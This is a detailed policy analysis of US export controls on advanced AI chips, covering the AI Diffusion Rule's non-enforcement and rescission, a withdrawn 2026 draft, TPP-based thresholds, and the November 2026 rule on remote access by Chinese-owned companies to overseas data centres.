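Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It also promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Kessler as promising an "inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

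The announcement came the same week as the president's Gulf visit. On 15 May the United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework that included a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt site, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt can power several hundred thousand advanced chips. The Emirates were in the rule's middle group, and a project of that size would have exceeded their national cap even if BIS had doubled it. To allow it, the administration would have had to rely on validated end users, which had their own published ceilings, or change the rule.

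A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the rule formally remained a regulation until November 2026. The department wrote in the web version of the release that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. In May 2026 GAO decided that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, submitting it would have given lawmakers a fast procedure for voting it down. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. In the decision, printed at Senator Warren's request in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO answered that Commerce had gone much further than choosing which cases to pursue, because it had suspended the duties of every company at once.

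Suspending the rule also weakened older controls that the rule had absorbed, which caused the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The licence requirement for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau dated from 2023, but the 2025 rule rewrote the paragraph containing it and made it part of the worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters were unsure whether the older one still applied. Their questions prompted BIS's clarification of 31 May 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

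Senator Warren described another gap in a letter of 17 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had used a front company to order advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, potentially millions of them according to the letter. BIS responded in January 2025 by creating the 3A090.a presumption for chips leaving a factory. The presumption only classifies the chip, so another provision has to require the licence. For most destinations, that provision was the worldwide requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. Warren argued that a factory could therefore again ship to an unvetted intermediary in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. Kessler had testified, correctly, that supplying a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but a manufacturer that does not know it is dealing with one has no reason to apply for a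 licence.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for Singapore and Malaysia, but not for most of the countries that the 2025 rule covered. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security states "has never been enforced". The caps therefore neither drove buyers to China nor stopped chips from getting there, and the predictions on both sides remain untested.

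### The draft of March 2026

Commerce spent much of 2025 working on a replacement. In June a BIS official called the rule's future the "big question", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025), and in late July Lutnick said the work was continuing. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, BIS's regulatory plan for 2026 combined the formal rescission with new export controls from the administration's AI Action Plan and set a deadline of the end of fiscal year 2026.

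In late February 2026, Commerce sent other agencies a draft rule for comment. It would have required American approval for AI chip shipments anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), which warned that officials might change it substantially or shelve it. The administration had objected to the burden of the Biden rule, but its own draft began with a similar worldwide requirement.

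The draft rules differed in how the approval process grew with the size of the order. Durán's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide* summarises Bloomberg's account of the steps. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then its latest, would go through a fairly simple review. A company building a larger cluster would need government clearance before applying for a licence. It might also have to disclose its business model or let American officials visit the site.

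If one company would own more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, the host government would have to take part. Washington would approve such a project only for allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI. The draft did not specify a ratio, so a government could not have known how much it would have to invest in the United States for each dollar spent on its own data centre.

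Commerce denied that it was bringing back the Biden rule. In a statement quoted in 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, it said that its Middle East agreements had successfully advanced exports and that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". That phrase fits the top step of the draft, which would have made the terms of the Gulf deals (security and investment in exchange for chips) a standing requirement for the largest projects everywhere.

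On 13 March the draft's status on a government website changed to withdrawn. The posting gave no reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An administration official told Bloomberg that the text had been only a draft and the discussions preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). That explains why the draft was easy to withdraw, but not why officials withdrew it.

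The most likely explanation is political. Reporters immediately compared the draft with a rule that the administration had spent almost a year condemning, and chip makers' shares fell when the story broke. There was also a practical problem that no official mentioned. BIS already had a backlog and fewer licensing officers than in 2024, and the draft would have added reviews, which take staff time even when simple, for sales to Germany, Japan and other allies that did not need a licence.

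Three days after the withdrawal, another part of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and software abroad. Fudan University rightly treats the program as separate from the withdrawn rule, although the timing made it look like a substitute. Participants still have to comply with the export controls.

On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on new rulemaking. By then BIS was already regulating country by country. The rule for the Emirates had taken effect four days earlier, and Morgan Lewis expects it to be the template if other strategic partners get similar treatment.

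### What each attempt fixed and what it left open

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Commerce draft, March 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Countries outside D:5 and Macau | Two groups with very different terms | A worldwide approval requirement |
| Small orders | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer in the middle group | Simple review up to 1,000 GB300s |
| Larger orders | Licences up to a national cap, or a separate allowance for validated end users | Advance clearance, possibly with disclosure and site visits |
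| Largest projects | Published ceilings, by company and country | Government-to-government terms above 200,000 GB300s |
| Investment in the United States | Not a condition | Required for the largest projects, at an unspecified ratio |
| Left to negotiation | Assurances that could double a national cap | Security commitments and investment |

The draft's threshold of 200,000 GB300s equals at least 8 billion TPP, since a GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, which scores 40,000. That is ten times the national cap in the 2025 rule and well above the 5.06 billion TPP that a national validated end user could have installed by 2027. The Trump administration's draft would have involved more governments in principle, but a company could have built a far larger cluster before its government had to negotiate anything.

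The two texts also differed in how they treated allies. Under the 2025 rule, a German company could buy 100,000 chips after signing a certificate, while its Polish competitor needed validated status. As reported, the draft would have put both through the same steps, so officials would not have had to decide which countries belonged on a list. But the German company would have faced a new licensing process, and officials would still have decided case by case whether to demand site visits or business information.

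A company could therefore have predicted its treatment much better under the 2025 rule than under the draft, even though the rule discriminated more between countries. The rule fixed the amounts and left only assurances to negotiate, and a government could at most double its cap. The draft fixed the size thresholds for each kind of review but left open what would be required for the largest projects. Someone designing common criteria could combine the draft's equal treatment of allies with the rule's published terms, but would have to give up some bargaining power. The administration showed no wish to do that in 2026. It wanted both a general rule and the freedom to set terms deal by deal, and it kept that freedom after the draft failed.

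## Criteria for the chip and the quantity

A common standard needs one measure for the chip and another for the quantity, and the choice of measure affects which buyers exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), while the Commerce draft of March 2026 counted GB300s. The November 2026 rule returned to TPP, and lets a data centre supply up to 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau before its chips need a licence.

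### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Nvidia lists 1,080,000 TFLOPS of dense 4-bit computing for a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs, or 15,000 for each GPU. Multiplied by the bit length, this gives each GPU a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The 4-bit result is used because the chip scores lower in other formats. AMD's MI325X does not support 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed is 2,615 TFLOPS, according to *AMD Instinct MI325X* by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, which gives it a TPP of 2,615 × 8 = 20,920. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed as each other and therefore the same TPP.

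| Chip | Best dense speed (TFLOPS) | Bits | TPP | Chips to reach 12 million | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 574 | 6 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 | 8 |

The same arithmetic puts the limits in the other rules on one scale:

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In GB300s |
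|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment that required notice to BIS, 2025 rule | 3.2 million | 200 | 53 |
| Remote access, November 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 | 200 |
| Small orders per buyer and year, 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 |
| Simple review, March 2026 draft | 60 million | 3,790 | 1,000 |
| National cap for 2025 to 2027, 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Talks with the host government, March 2026 draft | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 |

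Some of the spread is deliberate, because the November threshold applies only to customers that BIS distrusts. But part of it comes from measuring orders in chips. An official who considers 1,000 chips a small order allows almost four times as much computing power with GB300s as with H100s.

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power for training a large model. A GB300 reaches 5,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so 200 of them perform at most 10^18 operations a second. They would need more than three years to complete 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. Ten such sites working together could finish in about four months, so it matters whether a rule adds connected sites together. The November rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources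 and balance workloads as a unified whole.

### What each measure captures

| Measure | Captures | Misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | A chip's peak arithmetic speed | Memory, networking and software | The exporter calculates it, and a laboratory can test a sample |
| Performance density | Small chips that a buyer could combine | Large chips with the same total speed | Someone must measure the silicon inside the package |
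| Memory bandwidth | Speed at generating text with large models | Arithmetic speed, which matters more in training | A laboratory can test a sample |
| Number of chips | The size of a cluster of identical chips | Differences between models | An inspector can count them |
| Total TPP at a site | The capacity of a mixed collection of chips | Cooperation between sites, and how long the chips run | An inspector counts each model and multiplies by its score |
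| Electrical power | The scale of a site, including undeclared chips | The efficiency and the use of the chips | Meters and grid connections |

Exporters can calculate TPP from their own design data, but outsiders cannot always rely on published specifications. Nvidia's page for the DGX version of the GB300 rack lists 720,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits "without sparsity", or 10,000 per chip, which is twice the SemiAnalysis figure. If Nvidia's label were correct, a GB300 would have a TPP of 80,000, and 150 chips would total 12 million. The label is probably a mistake, since Nvidia's previous GB200 ran 8-bit work at half the speed of 4-bit work. BIS could resolve such discrepancies by publishing an official TPP for every model.

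The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment of H200-class chips to China. The same rule limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. This limit covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, but memory that the chip reaches through an interconnect counts toward "interconnect bandwidth" instead. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not limit it. A designer could therefore stay under the memory bandwidth limit by moving some memory behind an interconnect, although officials would see the unusual interconnect figure in the application.

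Chip counts are the easiest to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The paper recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. But a rule that counts chips must define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains one CPU and two GPUs, and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon. If the March draft's 1,000 GB300s meant superchips of this kind, the simple review would have covered 2,000 GPUs and 120 million TPP.

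Total TPP handles mixed sites better. Suppose an inspector finds 400 H100s, 100 MI325Xs and 60 GB300s. The H100s total about 6.3 million, the MI325Xs 2.1 million and the GB300s 3.6 million. Together they put the site just over the 12 million threshold, although no group comes near it alone. If the rule scored every chip at 8 bits, the GB300s would total 2.4 million and the site would be under the threshold.

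A limit per site also encourages an operator to split its chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that centres with as few as 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Inspectors would have to examine network connections and contracts to find out whether such centres are used together, and an operator can change both after an inspection.

A site's power draw is hard to hide, but it is a poor measure of the site's computing power. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300 at 2.12 kilowatts and the MI325X at 1.69, including cooling and other equipment. A site at the 12 million TPP threshold would draw about 420 kilowatts with GB300s and 970 with MI325Xs. The older MI300X has the same TPP as the MI325X but needs only 1.39 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI300X*. Power is more useful as a cross-check. An operator that declares 200 GB300s but has a ten-megawatt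 connection should be able to explain the difference.

### Why one score ranks chips imperfectly

The GB300 scores 60,000 and its predecessor, the GB200, scores 40,000. The entire increase comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia made 50 per cent faster while leaving 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. A developer that trains at 8 or 16 bits therefore gains no arithmetic speed from the newer chip, but 200 GB300s use up the same allowance as 300 GB200s.

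Number formats also distort comparisons between makers. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-centre GPUs of 2025, Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X. The AMD chip was 12 per cent faster at 16 bits and 63 times faster at 64 bits, a precision that scientific computing needs more than AI does. The Nvidia chip was seven times faster at 32 bits. These differences don't affect TPP, because each chip's highest score comes from shorter numbers. Based on the speeds in SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*, the MI355X scores about 40,300, a third below the GB300.

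BIS could score all chips at 8 bits, which would make the GB300 and the MI355X almost equal. But a company could then sell a chip with slow 8-bit and fast 4-bit arithmetic. Counting the highest score prevents this, though it treats some chips as stronger than they are for most work.

Memory causes larger errors when customers run models rather than train them. The chip has to read large parts of the model from memory to generate each token (a short piece of text), so memory bandwidth tends to limit the speed, as SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* explains. Memory size also matters, since a server with eight H100s cannot hold the 8-bit version of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

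SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* measures how many tokens each chip processes with DeepSeek R1, a model of the same size as V3. The figures below are for serving each user roughly 80 tokens a second. The last column assumes that throughput grows in proportion to the number of chips.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Chips at 12 million TPP | Tokens per second for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
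| H100 | 205 | 758 | 155,000 |
| H200 | 885 | 758 | 671,000 |
| MI325X | 592 | 574 | 340,000 |

The H200 processes more than four times as much as the H100, although their TPP is identical. The gap depends on the model and on the speed that users expect. SemiAnalysis found that at 40 tokens a second per user, the H100's throughput of 847 nearly matches the MI325X's 904. With the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, the two are almost level even at about 80 tokens a second per user.

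Adding a memory limit to TPP would capture the difference between the H100 and the H200, but not the one between the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has higher TPP and memory bandwidth than the H200, yet it handles fewer tokens in these tests. Software is a likely reason. The blog post *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) attributes the current gap between the two makers to the maturity of their software and to the networks that connect chips within a rack. The H200's lead is smaller in newer tests with coding agents, at 13 to 23 per cent in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 H200 vs MI325X*. All of these tests measure running a model, and the chips could rank differently in training.

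In a 2025 industry benchmark, a GB200 rack with 72 chips processed up to 30 times as much as a server with eight H200s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell AMD MI325X Showdown MLPerf Inference Benchmarks*. The rack has about 23 times the server's TPP, so TPP accounts for most of the advantage but not all of it. The fast network links that let the 72 chips work as one probably contributed to the rest.

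BIS has tried to control networking before. Its original 2022 rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were essentially its existing chips with slower connections. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised its computations to make up for the slower connections. BIS dropped the networking condition in 2023.

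For a legal threshold, TPP combined with memory bandwidth is more practical than a benchmark. Software updates raise measured performance after a chip has shipped, so a legal export could exceed a benchmark limit a year later without any change to the hardware. Peak speed stays the same, and it sets an upper bound that a skilled customer can approach. However, a threshold based on TPP and memory bandwidth will sometimes treat AMD's chips as stronger than they are in use.

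### How thresholds age

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years. If TPP grows at the same pace, 100 of the best chips will reach 12 million TPP about 17 months after the GB300's release. About two years after the release, a single 72-chip rack will reach that threshold, which now takes a small cluster.

As chips improve, a fixed threshold becomes stricter for buyers, but it can become looser from BIS's perspective because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Scher and Thiergart list this algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for any limit on computing. Officials therefore cannot decide whether to raise or lower the threshold from hardware trends alone.

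A threshold could instead be set relative to the best chip on sale. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that the company could export under the 2025 rules, and that approval of the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. BIS could write such a ratio into law. If exportable chips could have up to a third of the GB300's TPP, the limit would be 20,000, which would allow the H200 but not the MI325X. A year earlier, with the GB200 as the reference, the limit would have been about 13,300 and excluded both. The H200 would have become exportable only because Nvidia's newer chip was faster at 4-bit arithmetic. A relative threshold preserves the lead of whoever has the best chips, but it also means that the leading company can loosen the control by launching a faster chip.

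A cap set as a share of supply limits how many chips can be exported rather than which ones. The January 2026 rule lets exporters send China and Macau up to half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as they have shipped to American customers since the product's launch. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that this allows 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents if the MI325X is included. BIS had approved licences for 879,000 chips by May. The 850,000 H200s would total about 13.5 billion TPP, or 17 times the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap for countries such as Poland.

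Under this kind of limit, the allowance for an older product such as the H200 barely grows because American customers have mostly moved on from it, while CNAS puts the historical growth of American computing power at about threefold a year. But each new product that BIS adds brings its own allowance. The share also gives a larger allowance to the maker with the larger home market. Using CNAS's sales estimates, AMD could export the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s in MI325Xs, a twentieth of Nvidia's allowance, even if its Chinese customers had the same security measures. Inspectors cannot check the limit in a data centre because it depends on the maker's sales records.

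Scheduled revision is simpler if officials keep to the schedule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported in 2023 that exporters could expect updates at least once a year. BIS has changed the surrounding rules several times since, but the main threshold of 4,800 TPP is the same as in October 2022, when the H100 was Nvidia's best chip. The AI Diffusion Rule instead wrote future increases into its text. Its allowance for a national validated end user would have grown eightfold between early 2025 and late 2027, about twice as fast as chip speeds on the trend above. Companies could have planned around those numbers, but BIS would have had to amend the rule if its forecast proved wrong.

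A common standard could set a review date and state what happens if BIS misses it. For trusted buyers, the quantity limit could rise by about 60 per cent a year, which would keep the permitted number of top chips roughly constant. For buyers that BIS distrusts, the limit could stay the same until officials change it, so a missed deadline would not loosen the control.

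## Criteria for the customer and the use

Two hundred GB300s have the same TPP whether a Singaporean bank or a Chinese weapons laboratory uses them, so a common standard also needs criteria for customers and their purposes. US rules depend on the country where the chips go and on the headquarters and ultimate parent of the company that receives them. Since 19 November 2026, they have also depended on who uses the chips over a network, under a 132-page interim final rule that BIS published that day (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

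### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The licence requirement for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country dates from November 2023. D:5 has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea, but most of the difficult cases involve China.

In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement still applied despite the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, that decision suspended only licence requirements that depended on the destination, and this one depended on the buyer. In June 2026 an exporter could therefore send GB300s to a Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needed one to send them to a Chinese-owned data centre there.

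The guidance let genuine data-centre operators go on using, storing and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". It gave exporters no such assurance about past sales. BIS considered that the requirement had never lapsed, so an exporter that misread the rules in 2025 may have broken them. CM Trade Law advises exporters to consider disclosing possible violations voluntarily.

All of this concerned deliveries. A Chinese company that could not buy a server in Malaysia could still rent one there.

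### Why renting was not an export

BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing followed from how it defines an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS looked for something that leaves the country, such as hardware or software code. A customer who runs a program on somebody else's server receives neither, provided they cannot download the software and get no licence key or controlled technology.

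The November rule narrows this position but keeps it. BIS attached the new licence requirement to the chips, based on what the data centre will do with them, and did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Because the EAR already treat a change of use inside a foreign country as a transfer, the requirement can also apply long after the chips have arrived.

This control does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia. A delivery from one American company to another inside the United States is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering "overseas data centers".

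### The control on remote access

A supplier needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The control covers AI chips and the servers containing them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also applies to US-origin chips inside foreign-made equipment. Morrison Foerster point out that companies cannot use the usual allowance for small shares of US content when they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

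**Knowledge.** The test applies at the time of the transaction. If a server maker ships 1,000 GB300s to an operator that has publicly announced a contract to provide 500 of them to an AI company in Beijing, the server maker has reason to know. But it did nothing wrong if the operator signs that contract a year after the shipment. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, so a supplier that avoids asking about tenants takes a risk.

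**Linked data centres.** BIS counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

**Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts to exceed the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase. For example, a company that buys a second-hand data centre in Thailand would take on this duty.

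**Recommender systems.** BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for users of social media, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. This is the only case in which the purpose of the computing, not the identity of the customer, decides the outcome. A large Chinese video company could rent several thousand chips abroad to rank videos, but its provider would need a licence if the company used 201 GB300s to train a language model.

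**Existing services.** Data centres that exceeded the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that fail to do so "face future export restrictions". The wording requires them to have the licence by then, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline because of BIS's backlog. Shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

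Operators also have to decide what to disclose about past deployments. In the rule, BIS makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deployments, despite its earlier opinions on renting. An operator that applies for a licence to continue its service reveals to BIS that it has already been providing that service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the control as "further aligning" remote access with physical shipments. The alignment is only partial:

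| | Chinese-owned company buys chips abroad | Chinese-owned company rents chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| When a licence becomes necessary | From the first chip | Above 12 million TPP, or 200 GB300s |
| Who needs it | The seller | The supplier of the chips, or later the data centre |
| Review policy | Presumption of denial, which BIS kept in January 2026 | Case by case |
| Exemption for recommender systems | No | Yes |

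Renting chips benefits a customer as much as buying them while the contract lasts. There is still a reasonable argument for regulating renting less strictly, because a data centre can cut off a tenant in minutes, while a sold chip is hard to recover. But a Chinese company could rent 200 GB300s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 120 million TPP in total, while each operator would see only a customer at the threshold.

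### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The rule also makes the destination matter again for five countries where most buyers had not needed a licence. BIS describes their risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. These are different tests, because a country could have more smuggling than average and still be an acceptable place to send chips under supervision. That seems to be BIS's view, since it did not ban the exports.

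The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A company planning a data centre in the Philippines therefore has to consider that exports there could need a licence by the time the building is ready. BIS also intends to watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences for them include import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

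The exclusion for American-owned companies depends on monthly reports from the chip supplier, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Reports inform BIS after the fact, whereas a licence lets it refuse a delivery or attach conditions beforehand.

The exclusion does not cover the control on remote access, which applies worldwide. An American cloud company in Malaysia that wants to provide 300 GB300s to a Chinese customer needs a licence like anyone else. The exclusion makes a larger difference below the threshold, where the American company can receive its chips and rent 150 of them to a Chinese customer without a licence. A Malaysian company with the same tenants must wait for BIS to approve its chips, which delays it and puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

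Location is an easy criterion to apply because an exporter knows where it is sending a shipment, but it is crude. The licence requirement applies to a Brazilian hospital with no connection to China, and a smuggler can avoid it by moving to a country that is not on the list. A common standard could keep a list of higher-risk countries but publish the evidence for including each one and explain what its government would have to do to get the country removed.

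### A Singapore data centre with several tenants

Suppose a Singaporean company with no foreign parent wants 1,000 GB300s for a new data centre. It plans to rent 300 to a local bank, 350 to a Japanese car maker, and 150 to an online retailer in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The remaining 200 have no customer yet.

The exporter needs a licence for all 1,000 chips because they are going to Singapore and the data centre is not American-owned. The retailer doesn't affect this requirement, but it may well affect the review, since officials could ask about the tenants and attach a condition limiting what the retailer receives.

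The control on remote access would not require a licence at first. The retailer's 150 chips amount to 150 × 60,000 = 9 million TPP, and the bank and the car maker do not count. If the retailer later wants 210 chips to develop a language model, its total rises to 12.6 million TPP. The data centre, not the original exporter, would then need a licence before providing them.

Other arrangements for the same 210 chips lead to different results:

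| Arrangement | TPP for the retailer | Licence for remote access |
|---|---|---|
| All 210 from the Singapore site | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 150 directly and 60 through a reseller | 12.6 million | Yes, if the data centre has knowledge of the reseller's customer |
| 100 in Singapore and 110 at a linked site in Malaysia | 12.6 million | Yes |
| The same split between sites that are not linked | 6 million and 6.6 million | No |
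| All 210, used only to recommend products to shoppers | 12.6 million | No |

If the retailer bought its own servers and only rented floor space for them, it would count as a Chinese-owned buyer, and the seller would need a licence to sell it even one chip.

The recommender exemption causes the most practical difficulty. Suppose the retailer uses 150 chips for recommendations and 60 for its language model. Only the 60, which total 3.6 million TPP, should count towards the threshold. But at night, when most shoppers are asleep, the retailer could switch all 210 chips to the language model. The data centre would then exceed the threshold without adding any chips, and its operator might not notice, because operators do not normally inspect what their tenants run.

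An American-owned data centre would not have needed the first licence but would have needed the later one. The same is true of a Singaporean-owned data centre in Japan, because the rule requires a licence for exports to Japan only if the owner or the use triggers one.

### How clear the criteria are

*Ownership chains.* The test of headquarters and ultimate parent works well for a wholly owned subsidiary, but less well when no single company is in control. For example, two Chinese companies might own 30 and 25 per cent of a Singaporean AI developer, with the founders owning the rest. Chinese companies would then hold a majority, but the developer might not have an ultimate parent in China. The word "headquarters" can also be ambiguous for a company that has its registered office in the Cayman Islands, its managers in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing.

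BIS used a numerical test in a 2025 rule that places companies at least 50 per cent owned by certain listed parties under the same restrictions as their owners (Friedman, Connor and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Expands Impact of U.S. Export Controls with 50 Percent Rule*). BIS (2025) suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025. If BIS applied a 50 per cent test to the combined shares of owners from D:5 countries, it would cover the Singaporean developer, where such owners hold 55 per cent. Those owners could then avoid the test by selling 6 per cent of the company to a friendly investor, so the rule would also need a test of who actually controls the company.

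BIS already expects customer checks to cover "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from D:5 countries or Macau, which goes further than identifying the ultimate parent. An exporter that finds a Chinese shareholder with 10 per cent has done its due diligence, but the stake alone does not create a licence requirement. It would help exporters to know at what point such a stake should concern them.

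Some owners are also hard to trace for legal reasons. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm writing about the 50 per cent rule, warns that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. It also says that no commercial screening tool can add up the stakes of owners on different lists. A standard could instead require customers to certify who owns them, and deny chips to those that cannot. That would be simpler for exporters, but a front company would be willing to sign a false certificate.

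*"Significant" computing.* The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a numerical threshold for "significant", which is better than leaving it to judgement. But it is unclear whose computing should be added together, because BIS refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity". If three unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 100 GB300s, each has 6 million TPP and together they have 18 million. The cautious reading for a data centre would be to count them together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues on which companies should consider commenting.

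TPP also measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 190 GB300s all year gets about 1.66 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold. One that rents 800 for a weekend gets 38,400 chip-hours, less than a fortieth as much, but is at four times the threshold. If the aim is to prevent the training of large models, chip-hours per quarter would be a better measure. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. A limit on speed is still useful against a customer that wants to finish a job before anyone reacts, so a standard could include both limits.

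*Indirect access* plainly covers a reseller that rents chips and passes them on. A common standard must also specify how to treat companies that sell a service instead of the chips. For example, a Singaporean developer might run its own model on 1,000 GB300s and let Chinese businesses send it questions. Those businesses would use a great deal of computing power, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. However, treating every such subscription as access to chips would require ordinary software companies to apply for export licences. One workable boundary is whether the customer can choose what program the chips run. A business that can only send questions to a finished model could not use the developer's chips to train its own model, although it could still use the answers for harmful purposes.

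Customer checks could follow a model that BIS already uses for sales to China. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access, and requires applicants to list remote users by location and ultimate parent. A common standard could require the same list from any large data centre abroad, whoever owns it. If the lists went to BIS, officials could add up what one Chinese parent company rents from ten operators, which none of the operators can do alone.

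### First reactions

Stan reported an analyst's reaction to who wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the criteria, but BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret them in individual cases. If the agencies disagreed about linked sites or indirect access, companies would receive inconsistent decisions.

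Law firms immediately told their clients to review customers and contracts. Morrison Foerster expects "major implications for a broad set of industries" and suggests that companies raise their concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing services must have their licences, so even if BIS accepts a criticism of the threshold, it will have little time to change the text.

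Singapore's ministries responsible for trade and digital development said on 17 November that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The government called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

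Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data-centre boom. That could happen to operators that depend on Chinese tenants, but it is less likely for the region as a whole, because American cloud companies can keep bringing in chips and other operators can apply for licences. Much depends on how quickly BIS decides those applications.

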